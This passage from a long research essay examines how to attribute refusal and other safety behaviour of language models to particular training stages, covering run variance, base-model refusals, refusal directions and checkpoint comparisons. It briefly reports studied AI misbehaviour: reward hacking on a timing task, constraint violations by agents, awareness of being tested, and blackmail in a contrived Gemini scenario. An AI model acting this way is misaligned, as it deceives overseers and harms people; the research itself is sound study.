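| 2 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
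| 3 | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The first value of σ is probably too high for most comparisons, because it comes from the most extreme of several settings. It may also include some noise from sampling the answers, since Fraser and colleagues seem to have measured this case at a temperature of 0.7. But even 10.8 points is well below the 18 points that Tülu 3's safety datasets added to its safety average, so chance is an unlikely explanation for that result. The 3.7-point gap between Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think on SORRY-Bench is within both margins for single runs. Latif and colleagues' intervals don't settle the matter, because they cover only the uncertainty of the test and not what would happen if Ai2 trained the two models again. (Unsafe rates as low as these probably vary less between seeds, though.)

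The margins also hold only if σ is known. A developer who has to estimate it from the same few runs needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. With two runs per version, the multiplier is 4.3, which raises the margin for σ = 3.9 from 7.6 to almost 17 points. With five runs per version, it is 2.3, and the margin rises only from 4.8 to 5.7 points.

To detect a true difference δ with 80% probability, a developer needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs per version, which is more than these margins suggest. For σ = 3.9, that means 10 runs for a 5-point effect and 3 for a 10-point effect, or slightly more if σ is uncertain.

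*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, applies the same reasoning and requires two single runs to differ by more than 2.77σ, the margin in the first row of the table. According to the study, an estimate of σ from six runs gives the required number of runs only to within an order of magnitude. In its experiments, that number also changed by more than a factor of two depending on the amount of training data, so a σ from someone else's experiment is only a rough guide.

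### Why more prompts can't replace more runs

A larger test measures the trained models more precisely, but it doesn't show what other seeds would have produced. Let v be the variance of the measurement for a single prompt and m the number of prompts. If the measurement errors are independent, the standard error becomes

SE = √( (2/n) (σ² + v/m) )

As m grows, v/m shrinks toward zero and σ² stays the same. Once the test is reasonably large, only a higher n helps.

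In Chang and colleagues' experiment, sampling the answers contributed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points to a model's failure rate, compared with 2.1 points from the post-training seed. The combined standard deviation is √(2.1² + 0.15²), or 2.105 points. Collecting twice as many answers would lower it only to 2.103, while training a second model and averaging the two failure rates would lower it to 1.49.

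A test with only a few hundred prompts has more sampling error, but chance differences between training runs can still be larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between training runs was about twice the sampling variance that papers usually report. Its researchers had previously treated every difference between recipes as if the variance between runs were zero.

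### Pairing the prompts

Both versions should answer the same prompts and be compared prompt by prompt. Some prompts are easier to refuse than others, so if each version gets a different sample, one may get easier prompts. Using the same prompts largely cancels out these differences in difficulty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the benefit. If SE(A) and SE(B) are the standard errors of two models' scores and c is the correlation between their scores on individual prompts, the standard error of the difference is

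√( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2c SE(A) SE(B) )

If two models each refuse about half of 400 prompts, each refusal rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. With separate sets of prompts, the rates are uncorrelated and their difference has a standard error of 3.5 points. With the same prompts, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.5 points if the correlation is 0.5, and to 1.6 points if it is 0.8. Using the same prompts helps especially when comparing siblings because their shared base makes them fail on similar prompts, although the correlation will be lower if their safety data differ.

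Averaging several answers to each prompt helps further, since it raises c by removing random noise. For a coding benchmark with 164 questions, Wang (2025) calculated in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the smallest statistically significant difference fell from 11 points with unpaired single answers to 8 points with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging. These figures cover the test noise for two given models. Pairing the prompts reduces v/m in the formula above but leaves σ² unchanged.

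*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) recommends pairing training runs by using the same set of seeds for both versions, so that some of the random variation cancels out. Pairing seeds may help little when the change being tested is adding or removing safety examples, because the same seed then shuffles the two datasets into different orders. Starting both versions from the same base weights is more reliable because it removes all the variation from pretraining.

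## What does testing the base model show?

Sibling fine-tunes start from the same weights, and anyone can test those weights if the developer has published them. If the base model already refuses a request, post-training did not create that refusal, though it may have made it more reliable. If the base model doesn't refuse and the finished assistant does, some part of post-training caused the change, but not necessarily the safety training.

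The base model's refusal rate can also change how a gap between siblings should be interpreted. In the earlier invented example, sibling A refused 80% of a set of requests and sibling B refused 30%. If their base model refuses 50%, then B's training lowered its refusal rate by 20 points, and A's safety training can't explain that part of the gap.

### Base models that refuse

In a 2024 experiment, the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B refused 48% of harmful requests on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. The experiment tested an assumption common at the time, that models learn to refuse only in post-training because pretraining just teaches them to continue text. The researchers presented 100 harmful requests as messages to an assistant, used greedy decoding and looked for stock refusal phrases at the start of each answer.

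LLaMA 1 is the most informative of the three because Meta collected its web text before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the text should contain almost no ChatGPT refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, often replying that it didn't understand or couldn't help, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations that it probably picked up from the ChatGPT conversations in its training data. The researchers' best guess is that the base model refuses because people on the internet very often apologize for not being able to help.

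The researchers later tried Pythia 12B, an older base model trained on a public text collection. It refused only 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers, and much of its output was nonsense. It refused 100% with Vicuna's system prompt, which describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" but doesn't mention safety. Many of these refusals were again claims of inability, so the 100% rate is a poor measure of how well Pythia recognizes harm.

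Newer base models refuse too, at very different rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of 100 harmful requests and 1% of 100 harmless ones, while the Instruct version refused 98% and 0%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Olmo 3 7B base model refused 56.3% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest but only 5.5% of the 250 safe ones, which use similar language, so it was not just reacting to alarming words. When asked how to commit a massacre, it apologized and declined in all eight samples, but it readily explained how to "kill" a Python process.

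Refusal rates alone can be misleading for base models, because an answer that isn't a refusal may still not help with the request. Of the Olmo 3 base model's answers to unsafe prompts in Wang and colleagues' test, 56.3% were refusals and the grader labeled 27.3% as harmful, which leaves about 16% that were neither. A base model can therefore look much safer on a test that counts harmful answers than on one that counts refusals.

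### Assistant text in the pretraining data

Commenters on the 2024 experiment objected that recent base models were trained on much more than ordinary web text. According to Qwen2's technical report, its pretraining data included instruction data, as in earlier Qwen models, and some text written by Qwen models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. These base models' refusals may therefore come from choices their developers made before post-training.

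The researchers replied that the models had still learned only by predicting the next token, which is what normally defines a base model. They accepted that the text was not simply "the internet" and added this to their list of limitations. They also pointed to LLaMA 1 as a purer case. Its refusals show that a model can learn to refuse without much text from AI assistants. But those refusals differ in style from those of Qwen and Gemma, so they don't show that the newer models learned to refuse in the same way.

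Evidence from 2025 and 2026 strengthens the objection. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), developers commonly include instruction data late in pretraining, and even a share of about 1% reduces the instruction tuning needed later. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 17 billion tokens of instruction data from the Flan collection among the midtraining sources for OLMo 2. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report that Flan made up 5% of the 100-billion-token midtraining mix and Tülu 3's SFT data another 1.1%.

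The Tülu 3 data matters most here because its published version includes safety and non-compliance datasets. Unless Ai2 removed them, the Olmo 3 base model has already been trained on examples written to teach refusal. Wang and colleagues found refusal-like text in the model's pretraining and midtraining sources. They collected 1,800 documents with a paragraph that opens with a phrase such as "As an AI" or "I cannot", though that number doesn't show how common such documents are.

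Finding refusals in the data doesn't prove that they caused the base model's behavior. Wang and colleagues have causal evidence for a different behavior, step-by-step reasoning. Many reasoning examples in Olmo 3's midtraining data open with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced this word with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model from the same checkpoint, with the same seed and data order. When its answers to math problems were started with "Chicken", the retrained model solved 37.2% of them, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. So a base model can learn from midtraining data to associate an opening word with a kind of answer. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with refusals.

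Ettinger and colleagues trained two models on an intermediate Olmo 3 midtraining mix, one with and one without the mix's instruction data and reasoning traces. Adding the data raised the average capability score from 48.8 to 50.7. The published comparison covers only capabilities. Testing both models for refusals would show how much of the base model's tendency to refuse comes from this data.

Some researchers deliberately build safety training into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) adds a round of training on documents and reasoning traces between pretraining and post-training. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) tested such methods directly on base models. Attacks succeeded 9.89% of the time on the ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% on two versions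 whose pretraining text included regular safety reflections. *Alignment Pretraining* varied the pretraining text about AI systems for models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding examples of well-behaved AI improved the models' alignment much more than filtering out negative discussion of AI did.

A refusal in the base model is evidence that post-training didn't create it, but the developer may still have taught it during pretraining. If part of the safety training took place there, both siblings have it, and comparing either one with the base model will understate the total effect of the developer's safety work.

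### A behavior can be missing under one prompt and present under another

Pythia's jump from 13% to 100% shows how much a base model's refusal rate can depend on the prompt. System prompts affect chat models too, but context affects a base model even more, because its training has not settled which speaker it should imitate. One commenter on the 2024 experiment suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples for a "henchman" than for an "assistant".

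Wang and colleagues got similarly large changes from the Olmo 3 base model without changing the request. They fixed the first few tokens of the answer and let the model write the rest. It refused between about 18% and 99% of the same unsafe prompts, depending on the opening. Two openings with the same word, but different punctuation and spacing before it, gave refusal rates of 38% and 82%.

A short calculation shows why this matters for attribution. Let c be the opening of an answer and x the request. The probability of a refusal is then

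P(refusal | x) = Σ P(c | x) P(refusal | x, c)

where the sum runs over all possible openings. Post-training can raise this probability by making some openings more likely, even if it doesn't change how the model continues after any of them. Suppose a model uses only two openings, one followed by a refusal 99% of the time and the other 18% of the time. If it picks the first opening for 47% of unsafe requests, it refuses 56% of them. If post-training raises that share to 99%, the refusal rate becomes 98%.

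Real post-training probably does more than this. The opening that made Olmo 3 refuse 99% of unsafe prompts also made it refuse 89% of safe ones, so a useful assistant has to learn when to use it. But early tokens do matter. Wang and colleagues found that on math problems, reinforcement learning changed the base model's predictions mostly at the first two tokens of the answer. They also cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others in which safety training mostly affected the first few tokens.

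A base model that fails to refuse under one prompt may therefore still be able to refuse under another. Before claiming that safety training created a behavior, a researcher should test the base model with several layouts and system prompts, including one that describes an assistant, and report all the results. Even if the base model often shows the behavior under one special prompt, safety training has a real effect when it turns a rare behavior into the default, because users care about what a model does by default.

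### Comparing what happens inside the models

Behavior alone can't show whether post-training strengthened a mechanism that the base model already had or built a new one. To find out, researchers compare activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. A common method is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones:

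r = mean activation (harmful) − mean activation (harmless)

The result r is called the refusal direction, because strengthening or weakening it in an assistant changes how often the assistant refuses.

In the 2024 experiment, directions from the Qwen and Gemma chat models could also increase or reduce refusals in their base models. The researchers concluded that post-training had reinforced an existing mechanism. In the LLaMA 1 base model, they could increase refusals but not reduce them, so its refusals may work differently.

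Du and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model's refusal direction had very little in common with those of the two post-trained versions they studied. Using the base model's direction to weaken refusals in the Instruct model lowered its refusal rate only from 98% to 95%, while using the Instruct model's own direction had a very large effect. The base model's direction also transferred poorly in their tests on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, two of the models from the 2024 experiment.

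The two results are compatible, because the 2024 experiment mainly applied chat models' refusal directions to base models, while Du and colleagues applied base models' directions to chat models. Du and colleagues also report that transfer from chat to base works. Apparently the chat model's direction can activate some machinery for refusing in the base model, but the chat model's refusals depend on more than the base model's direction captures. The method isn't at fault, since Du and colleagues used much the same one to find a direction for whether a statement is true, and that direction was nearly the same before and after post-training. Transfer from base to chat may also work poorly because Llama 3.1 8B refuses only about a fifth of harmful requests, so its "refusal direction" may mostly represent the topic of the request.

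The broader assistant persona also seems to come partly from the base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the direction associated with that persona from two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and applied it to their base models. When the base models described themselves, they sounded more like therapists or consultants and used more words such as "friendly" and "kind". Post-training seems to have added the idea of being an AI to these helpful human characters.

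Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing concepts in new situations. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, here 100 out of 65,536. Each feature ideally stands for one recognizable concept. They built dictionaries from the activations of six base models and found that the dictionaries described the chat versions' activations only 7% to 8% worse than the base models'. They found hardly any loss for the Qwen models and attribute this to the large amount of conversation data in Qwen's pretraining.

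They then looked at refusals in Gemma 2 2B. In both the base and the chat model, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones. Only 5 features were on both lists. Interventions based on the chat model's list strongly affected its refusals, while those based on the base model's list had much less effect. Galichin and colleagues conclude that post-training makes existing features start responding to harmful requests.

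This is good evidence that a chat model can build its refusals from concepts already in the base model, but weaker evidence about what training changed. Galichin and colleagues used the chat template for the chat model and a plain layout for the base model, so some of the 59 features that differ may reflect the prompt format. Running the chat model on the plain layout as well would separate the effect of format from that of training. They also say that base models don't refuse, which is hard to reconcile with the refusals of Gemma 2 9B and other base models. Their more general comparison doesn't have the format problem, because it used the same web text for both models. On the roughly one in seven tokens where the activations differed substantially, the two models shared between 10% and 50% of their active features.

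All of these studies compare a base model with a model that has had at least SFT, so none of them isolates a safety step. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, did isolate one, in small models trained on an artificial language. Each input combines a task with an object, and the combination determines whether it is safe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and harmful with "bomb". They first trained the models to follow instructions and then gave them safety training. The change in a layer's weights due to the safety step is

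ΔW = W(after safety training) − W(after instruction training)

This change strongly affected how the model processed unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on how it processed safe ones. The activations for safe and unsafe inputs separated into two clusters, which were farther apart for DPO than for SFT.

Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but there they compared base models with chat models. They call the chat models "safety fine-tuned", although these models also went through the rest of Meta's post-training. The similar clusters make it plausible that safety training works the same way in real assistants, but this comparison can't show which part of post-training produced them.

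*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) tested whether a model's activations can show what it was trained on. It used 33 models, each fine-tuned on a narrow subject such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice, and measured how fine-tuning had changed their activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without access did so for 39%, even though it could send the models ten times as many prompts. In a test on a subset of the models, the traces were still readable when the fine-tuned models were compared with the original base model, so that the differences also included the effects of all the chat training.

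This method is unlikely to reveal ordinary safety training. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no readable trace, and that mixing in unrelated data weakens the traces of narrow training. When the two kinds of data were mixed in equal amounts, the agents on average identified only the general subject of the narrow training. Developers usually mix safety examples with a much larger amount of other data, so finding no trace would not show that a sibling had no safety training. A separate round of training on only refusals might be easier to detect, but none of the 33 models had one.

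### Why chat minus base is not the effect of the safety step

In the earlier notation, leaving out the seed and using the same test throughout, the finished assistant's score minus the base model's score is

[ Y(b, d, 0) − Y(b) ] + [ Y(b, d, 1) − Y(b, d, 0) ]

where Y(b) is the base model's score. The first bracket is the effect of all the other post-training, and only the second is the effect of the safety step. In the invented example, A refused 55% of requests without its safety step and 78% with it, a difference of 23 points. If the base model refuses 20%, chat minus base is 58 points. If the base model refuses 70%, it is 8 points. The effect of the safety step is 23 points in both cases.

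The first bracket can be large in real models. Latif and colleagues tested five versions of Olmo 3 7B that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. None of the five was trained for safety. The table compares their rates of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench with those of the base model and the finished Instruct model.

| Training after the base model | Unsafe answers | Change from base, in points |
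|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, instruction following | 10.3% | −28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, mixed tasks | 20.2% | −18.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, code | 25.7% | −13.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, math | 35.1% | −3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, general | 55.7% | +16.7 |
| Full Instruct post-training | 3.9% | −35.1 |

Training on instruction following alone lowered the unsafe rate by almost 29 points, about four fifths of the drop for the finished Instruct model. Safety data may have contributed more than the remaining fifth, because the two kinds of training may interact and some of the "safe" answers may be useless. Still, someone comparing only the base model and the instruction-following version could easily mistake the difference for the result of safety training. The general version's unsafe rate was 17 points higher than the base model's, so a safety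 step added to that kind of training would have to reverse the increase before it showed any benefit over the base model.

The same problem affects comparisons of refusal rates. Vicuna probably inherited its refusals from ChatGPT, so comparing it with its base model doesn't measure the effect of a dedicated safety step. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate rose from 21% to 99% after Tülu 3's SFT, but Lambert and colleagues' ablation suggests that the safety datasets may account for only part of that increase. Some chat models refuse much less often. In the tests for *Refuse without Refusal*, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of harmful requests. Mistral AI has not published how it trained the model, so even a precise measurement of its base model would not show how many of its refusals came from safety training.

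## Can comparing checkpoints show which training stage is responsible?

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant measures all of post-training at once. If the developer also saved the model after each stage, one can run the same test on every checkpoint and credit each change to the stage between two of them. Let Y₀ be the score of the base model, Y₁ the score after SFT, Y₂ after preference optimization and Y₃ after reinforcement learning. Then

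Y₃ − Y₀ = (Y₁ − Y₀) + (Y₂ − Y₁) + (Y₃ − Y₂)

The three parts always add up to the whole, which can make the method look more conclusive than it is. Each part is only the effect of a stage on the particular model it was applied to.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model refuses 20% of harmful requests. SFT alone would raise this to 80%, DPO alone would also raise it to 80%, and both together would raise it to 85%. If SFT comes first, comparing checkpoints attributes 60 points of the increase to SFT and 5 to DPO. If DPO comes first, it attributes 60 to DPO and 5 to SFT, even though the two stages would have the same effect alone.

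If a stage's effect is instead defined as what the finished model would lose without it, each stage gets credit for only 5 points, because the other stage would make up for most of the loss. The remaining 55 points of the total increase can't be credited to either stage in particular.

Measuring that loss normally requires retraining. Zhang and colleagues propose an estimate that takes less compute and uses the record of the original training run. They calculate how each training step's change to the weights would carry through later steps to the final model, then add up the results for a whole stage. They tested this on tasks such as image classification and detecting toxic text. The calculation is a linear approximation, so it is probably less reliable for a long stage that changes a model a lot than for a few steps.

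### Gemini after SFT alone

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes a simple checkpoint comparison that Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran in 2026. The team fine-tuned the pretraining-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's SFT data, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

| Evaluation | What the team measured |
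|---|---|
| ODCV | How often an AI agent violates constraints while pursuing a goal |
| Alignment dilemmas | How often the model makes the wrong decision, and how often it seems aware of being tested |
| Safety | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
| Reward hacking | How often the model cheats when asked to speed up an algorithm that a fixed script will time |
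| User prompts | Several behaviors in the model's reasoning and answers on 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users |

The SFT-only and production models had "remarkably similar" scores across these evaluations. Google DeepMind concludes that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from the combination of pretraining and SFT, which the team had not expected. The team does not claim that this applies to other model families, and notes that the result may change in future versions of Gemini.

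This is good evidence that the later stages made little net difference to these measures once Gemini had gone through this SFT. But later training could include changes that cancel out. For example, reinforcement learning on coding tasks might make cheating more common while a safety reward makes it rarer. The published error bars also leave out chance variation between training runs.

Reinforcement learning may still be able to change these behaviors despite this result. As in the invented example, SFT may have left it little to change. One commenter on the post suggested that Google's safety reinforcement learning might be ineffective, in which case a developer with a stronger safety reward could get a different result. Another asked how the models score after pretraining alone. Without those scores, nobody can separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. A third asked whether the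 experiment used exactly the same SFT data and settings as the production models. If it didn't, the results may partly reflect those differences.

### Which SFT data mattered?

Gemini's SFT data contains many kinds of examples, and comparing the model before and after the later stages doesn't show which kinds mattered. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, investigated this by studying three unwanted traits that Gemini has after SFT: expressing negative emotion when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is 2026, and blackmailing someone in a contrived test scenario.

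The team fine-tuned the Gemini 3 Flash base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and varied which model had written the answers. The date confusion and blackmail persisted with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not with the original answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 gave a similar pattern to the original ones. Negative emotion depended more on the prompts than on which model had answered them.

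The team then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For 734 prompts, at least one of the two available answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and the original answers for the rest produced date confusion, and doing the reverse prevented it. But deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play.

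Deleting suspicious examples is a poor test of whether they can cause a behavior, because milder or related examples elsewhere in the data may have the same effect. If a model keeps refusing after its developer removes the refusals from one safety dataset, for example, those refusals may still have been enough to teach it to refuse.

Safety examples can also affect behavior that has little to do with refusing. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 of the 10,000 prompts increased blackmail. These were the prompts that came from the safety dataset WildGuardMix and that either Gemini or the original source refused. The team describes its results as preliminary and can't yet say which properties of the answers are responsible.

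These experiments also make it harder to conclude that SFT is responsible. If the model that wrote the SFT answers learned a behavior through reinforcement learning, SFT can pass it on, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. A researcher comparing checkpoints would then attribute the behavior to SFT, even if it would not exist without reinforcement learning on the earlier model.

### The same stage after different histories

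The Gemini experiment followed one sequence of training stages. One sequence isn't enough to separate a stage's effect from what the model inherited from earlier stages, so Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared five sequences in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They studied opinions instead of refusals, which let them control which view the training data favored.

Liu and colleagues started with multiple-choice questions from US surveys on which two groups gave different majority answers. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans, people with and without a college degree (leaving out those with only some college education), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For each pair, they trained on half of the questions, in 25 wordings each, and kept the other half for testing. They made eleven mixtures, in which the first group's answer counted as correct for 0%, 10%,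 20% and so on to 100% of the examples.

The three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, had no usable scores before training because each picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set. Comparing the base model with the SFT checkpoint would have mostly measured whether the model had learned to answer in the right format. All five paths therefore start with SFT. The later stages are DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In the main experiment, only the last stage used one of the eleven mixtures, and earlier stages used the balanced one.

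If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and the model's answers then match the Democrats' answers on 85% of the questions, the model has amplified the imbalance by 15 percentage points. The table gives the amplification on questions covered in training, averaged over the three pairs of groups and the eight unbalanced mixtures between 10% and 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points.

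| Training path | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 |

Llama amplified the imbalance by 11.7 points when GRPO came directly after SFT, but by only 3.5 points when a balanced DPO stage came in between, with the same GRPO stage and data. OLMo shows a similar drop. In most cases, the models entering GRPO had no strong preference for either group, so testing their opinions just before that stage would not have predicted how much it would amplify the imbalance.

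Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model more confident, which leaves GRPO less to learn from. GRPO samples eight answers to each prompt and calculates the advantage of answer i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

If all eight answers pick the same option, their rewards are nearly equal and show almost nothing about which option is better. Liu and colleagues measured confidence on a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (one option certain). After balanced training, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT alone and about 0.7 for SFT followed by DPO. On a question with two options, the favored option would then have a probability of roughly 79% without DPO and 95% with it. At the sampling temperature of 0.7 used in training, all eight answers would agree about 31% of the time without DPO and 88% of the time with it. This difference could explain the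 results for Llama and OLMo, but not why amplification rose in Qwen.

Swapping DPO and GRPO also changed Llama's amplification, which was 3.5 points with GRPO last and 17.2 points with DPO last. But only the last stage used unbalanced data, so the swap changed both the order and which method trained on that data.

The large differences for Llama are unlikely to be due to chance. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the agreement score for a given mixture ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and path, and the averages in the table cover many mixtures. Qwen's 3.5-point rise is more likely to be due to chance.

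It is also unclear to what extent the models learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the learned preference usually reversed too, so the models had partly learned to favor certain option numbers. When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, their agreement scores roughly matched the training mixture. The study therefore supports the claim that a stage's effect depends on earlier stages better than it supports claims about the values of real assistants.

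### Preferences that survive later stages

Liu and colleagues also tested whether further training could remove an existing preference. They used SFT to train eleven versions of Llama that sided with Democrats on 0% to 99% of the questions, then trained each version further. A second round of SFT made every version neutral when 40% to 60% of the new answers came from Democrats. DPO on balanced data changed the models little, and it made the most partisan ones neutral only when a clear majority of the new data favored the other side.

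Combining DPO and GRPO made preferences even harder to remove. With GRPO last, 4 of the 11 versions of Llama did not become neutral with any mixture, nor did 5 of Qwen and 8 of OLMo. With DPO last, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo. But models trained with both methods had gone through two stages of biased training before the last stage, while those on the shorter paths had gone through only one, which may explain part of the difference.

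A model's training history can affect its behavior in ways that its score doesn't show. Liu and colleagues told their models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the opposing group's answer. Among the two-stage Llama models that favored Democrats at the end, this instruction changed 39% of the relevant answers if SFT had left the model neutral, but 14% if SFT had already made it favor Democrats. Two siblings with the same refusal rate may likewise differ in how easily a user can talk them out of refusing. A training stage could affect this without changing the refusal rate, so a checkpoint comparison should include adversarial prompts as well as plain requests.

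### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

Researchers have also compared checkpoints to find out why post-trained models give less varied answers, a behavior people once blamed on RLHF in text-davinci-002. An early example is *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which found that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next tokens and the variety of whole outputs differently.

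Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summarization, math, code and creative writing. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and used the average distance between the answers' embeddings to measure how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the reported change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. The last row is an average over six models that Ai2 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

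| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of stages and ended with similar diversity, but Think lost nearly all of its diversity during SFT, while Instruct also lost a lot during DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data. Two models wrote the answers in Think's SFT data, whereas Instruct's came from a wider range of sources, so Think had little diversity left to lose during DPO. This is plausible, but Think and Instruct differ in more than their data, and Karouzos and colleagues did not retrain either one with only the data changed.

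Most importantly, the two lines have different starting points. Ai2 trained Instruct from Think's SFT checkpoint, not directly from the base model. That checkpoint had 38% of the base model's diversity, and Instruct's SFT raised this to 62%. This stage increased diversity by 24 points, but comparing its result with the base model would show a 38-point decrease. Choosing the wrong predecessor can reverse the sign of a stage's measured effect.

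Because of the shared checkpoint, Instruct was trained on Think's SFT safety examples before its own, so it received more safety training than a comparison of the two SFT datasets suggests. This makes additional safety training a more plausible explanation for Instruct's lower unsafe rates, though the siblings' later training stages still differ in many other ways.

### A control for visible reasoning

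Think writes out its reasoning before it answers and Instruct doesn't, so the difference in diversity might come from the format rather than from what the models learned. Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final answers, but the reasoning could still have made those answers more alike. As a control, they tested all three Think checkpoints with an empty reasoning section inserted before the answer, which made the models answer directly.

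Diversity did not recover in any task category at any of the three stages. It rose slightly on an instruction-following test and in creative writing, but by much less than it had fallen from the base model. Accuracy, however, fell by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers. These results are good evidence that the lost variety is a property of the weights, although the models were working in an unfamiliar format.

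Some of the drop in diversity comes from improvement, because a base model that gives many different wrong answers becomes less varied when it learns to give the right one. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On the coding test HumanEval, less than 10% of the drop remained, compared with 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval. Safety tests have the same problem when a training stage makes a model better at following instructions.

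### Opposite results at 7B and 13B

Even within one model family, the stage with the largest effect can change from one model size to another. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

A model that always chose evenly among four tokens would have a branching factor of 4. Yang and colleagues measured how much the branching factor fell at each training stage when two OLMo 2 models wrote stories.

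| Model | Drop from SFT | Drop from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT is the main cause of the narrowing in the smaller model and DPO in the larger one. Yang and colleagues conclude that how much each stage contributes depends on the training recipe and the model's scale. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, both models used the same SFT mix of 939,104 prompts, but Ai2 built a separate preference dataset for each, sampling the answers from SFT models of the matching size. The reversal is therefore not purely an effect of size. The SFT mix can't explain why SFT affected the two models so differently, which leaves the base models, the training settings and chance as possible explanations. The comparison covers only one released model of each size.

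Yang and colleagues also tested a public pipeline in which several methods branch off from one SFT checkpoint. SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO each lowered it further to 2.17. Because DPO and PPO started from the same weights, this is a much better way to compare the two methods than comparing consecutive stages. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preference data preserved more variety. In this pipeline, as in Olmo 3 Think and OLMo 2 7B, most of the narrowing happened before any preference training, so RLHF can't be the general explanation for it.

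### When a stage mixes safety data with other data

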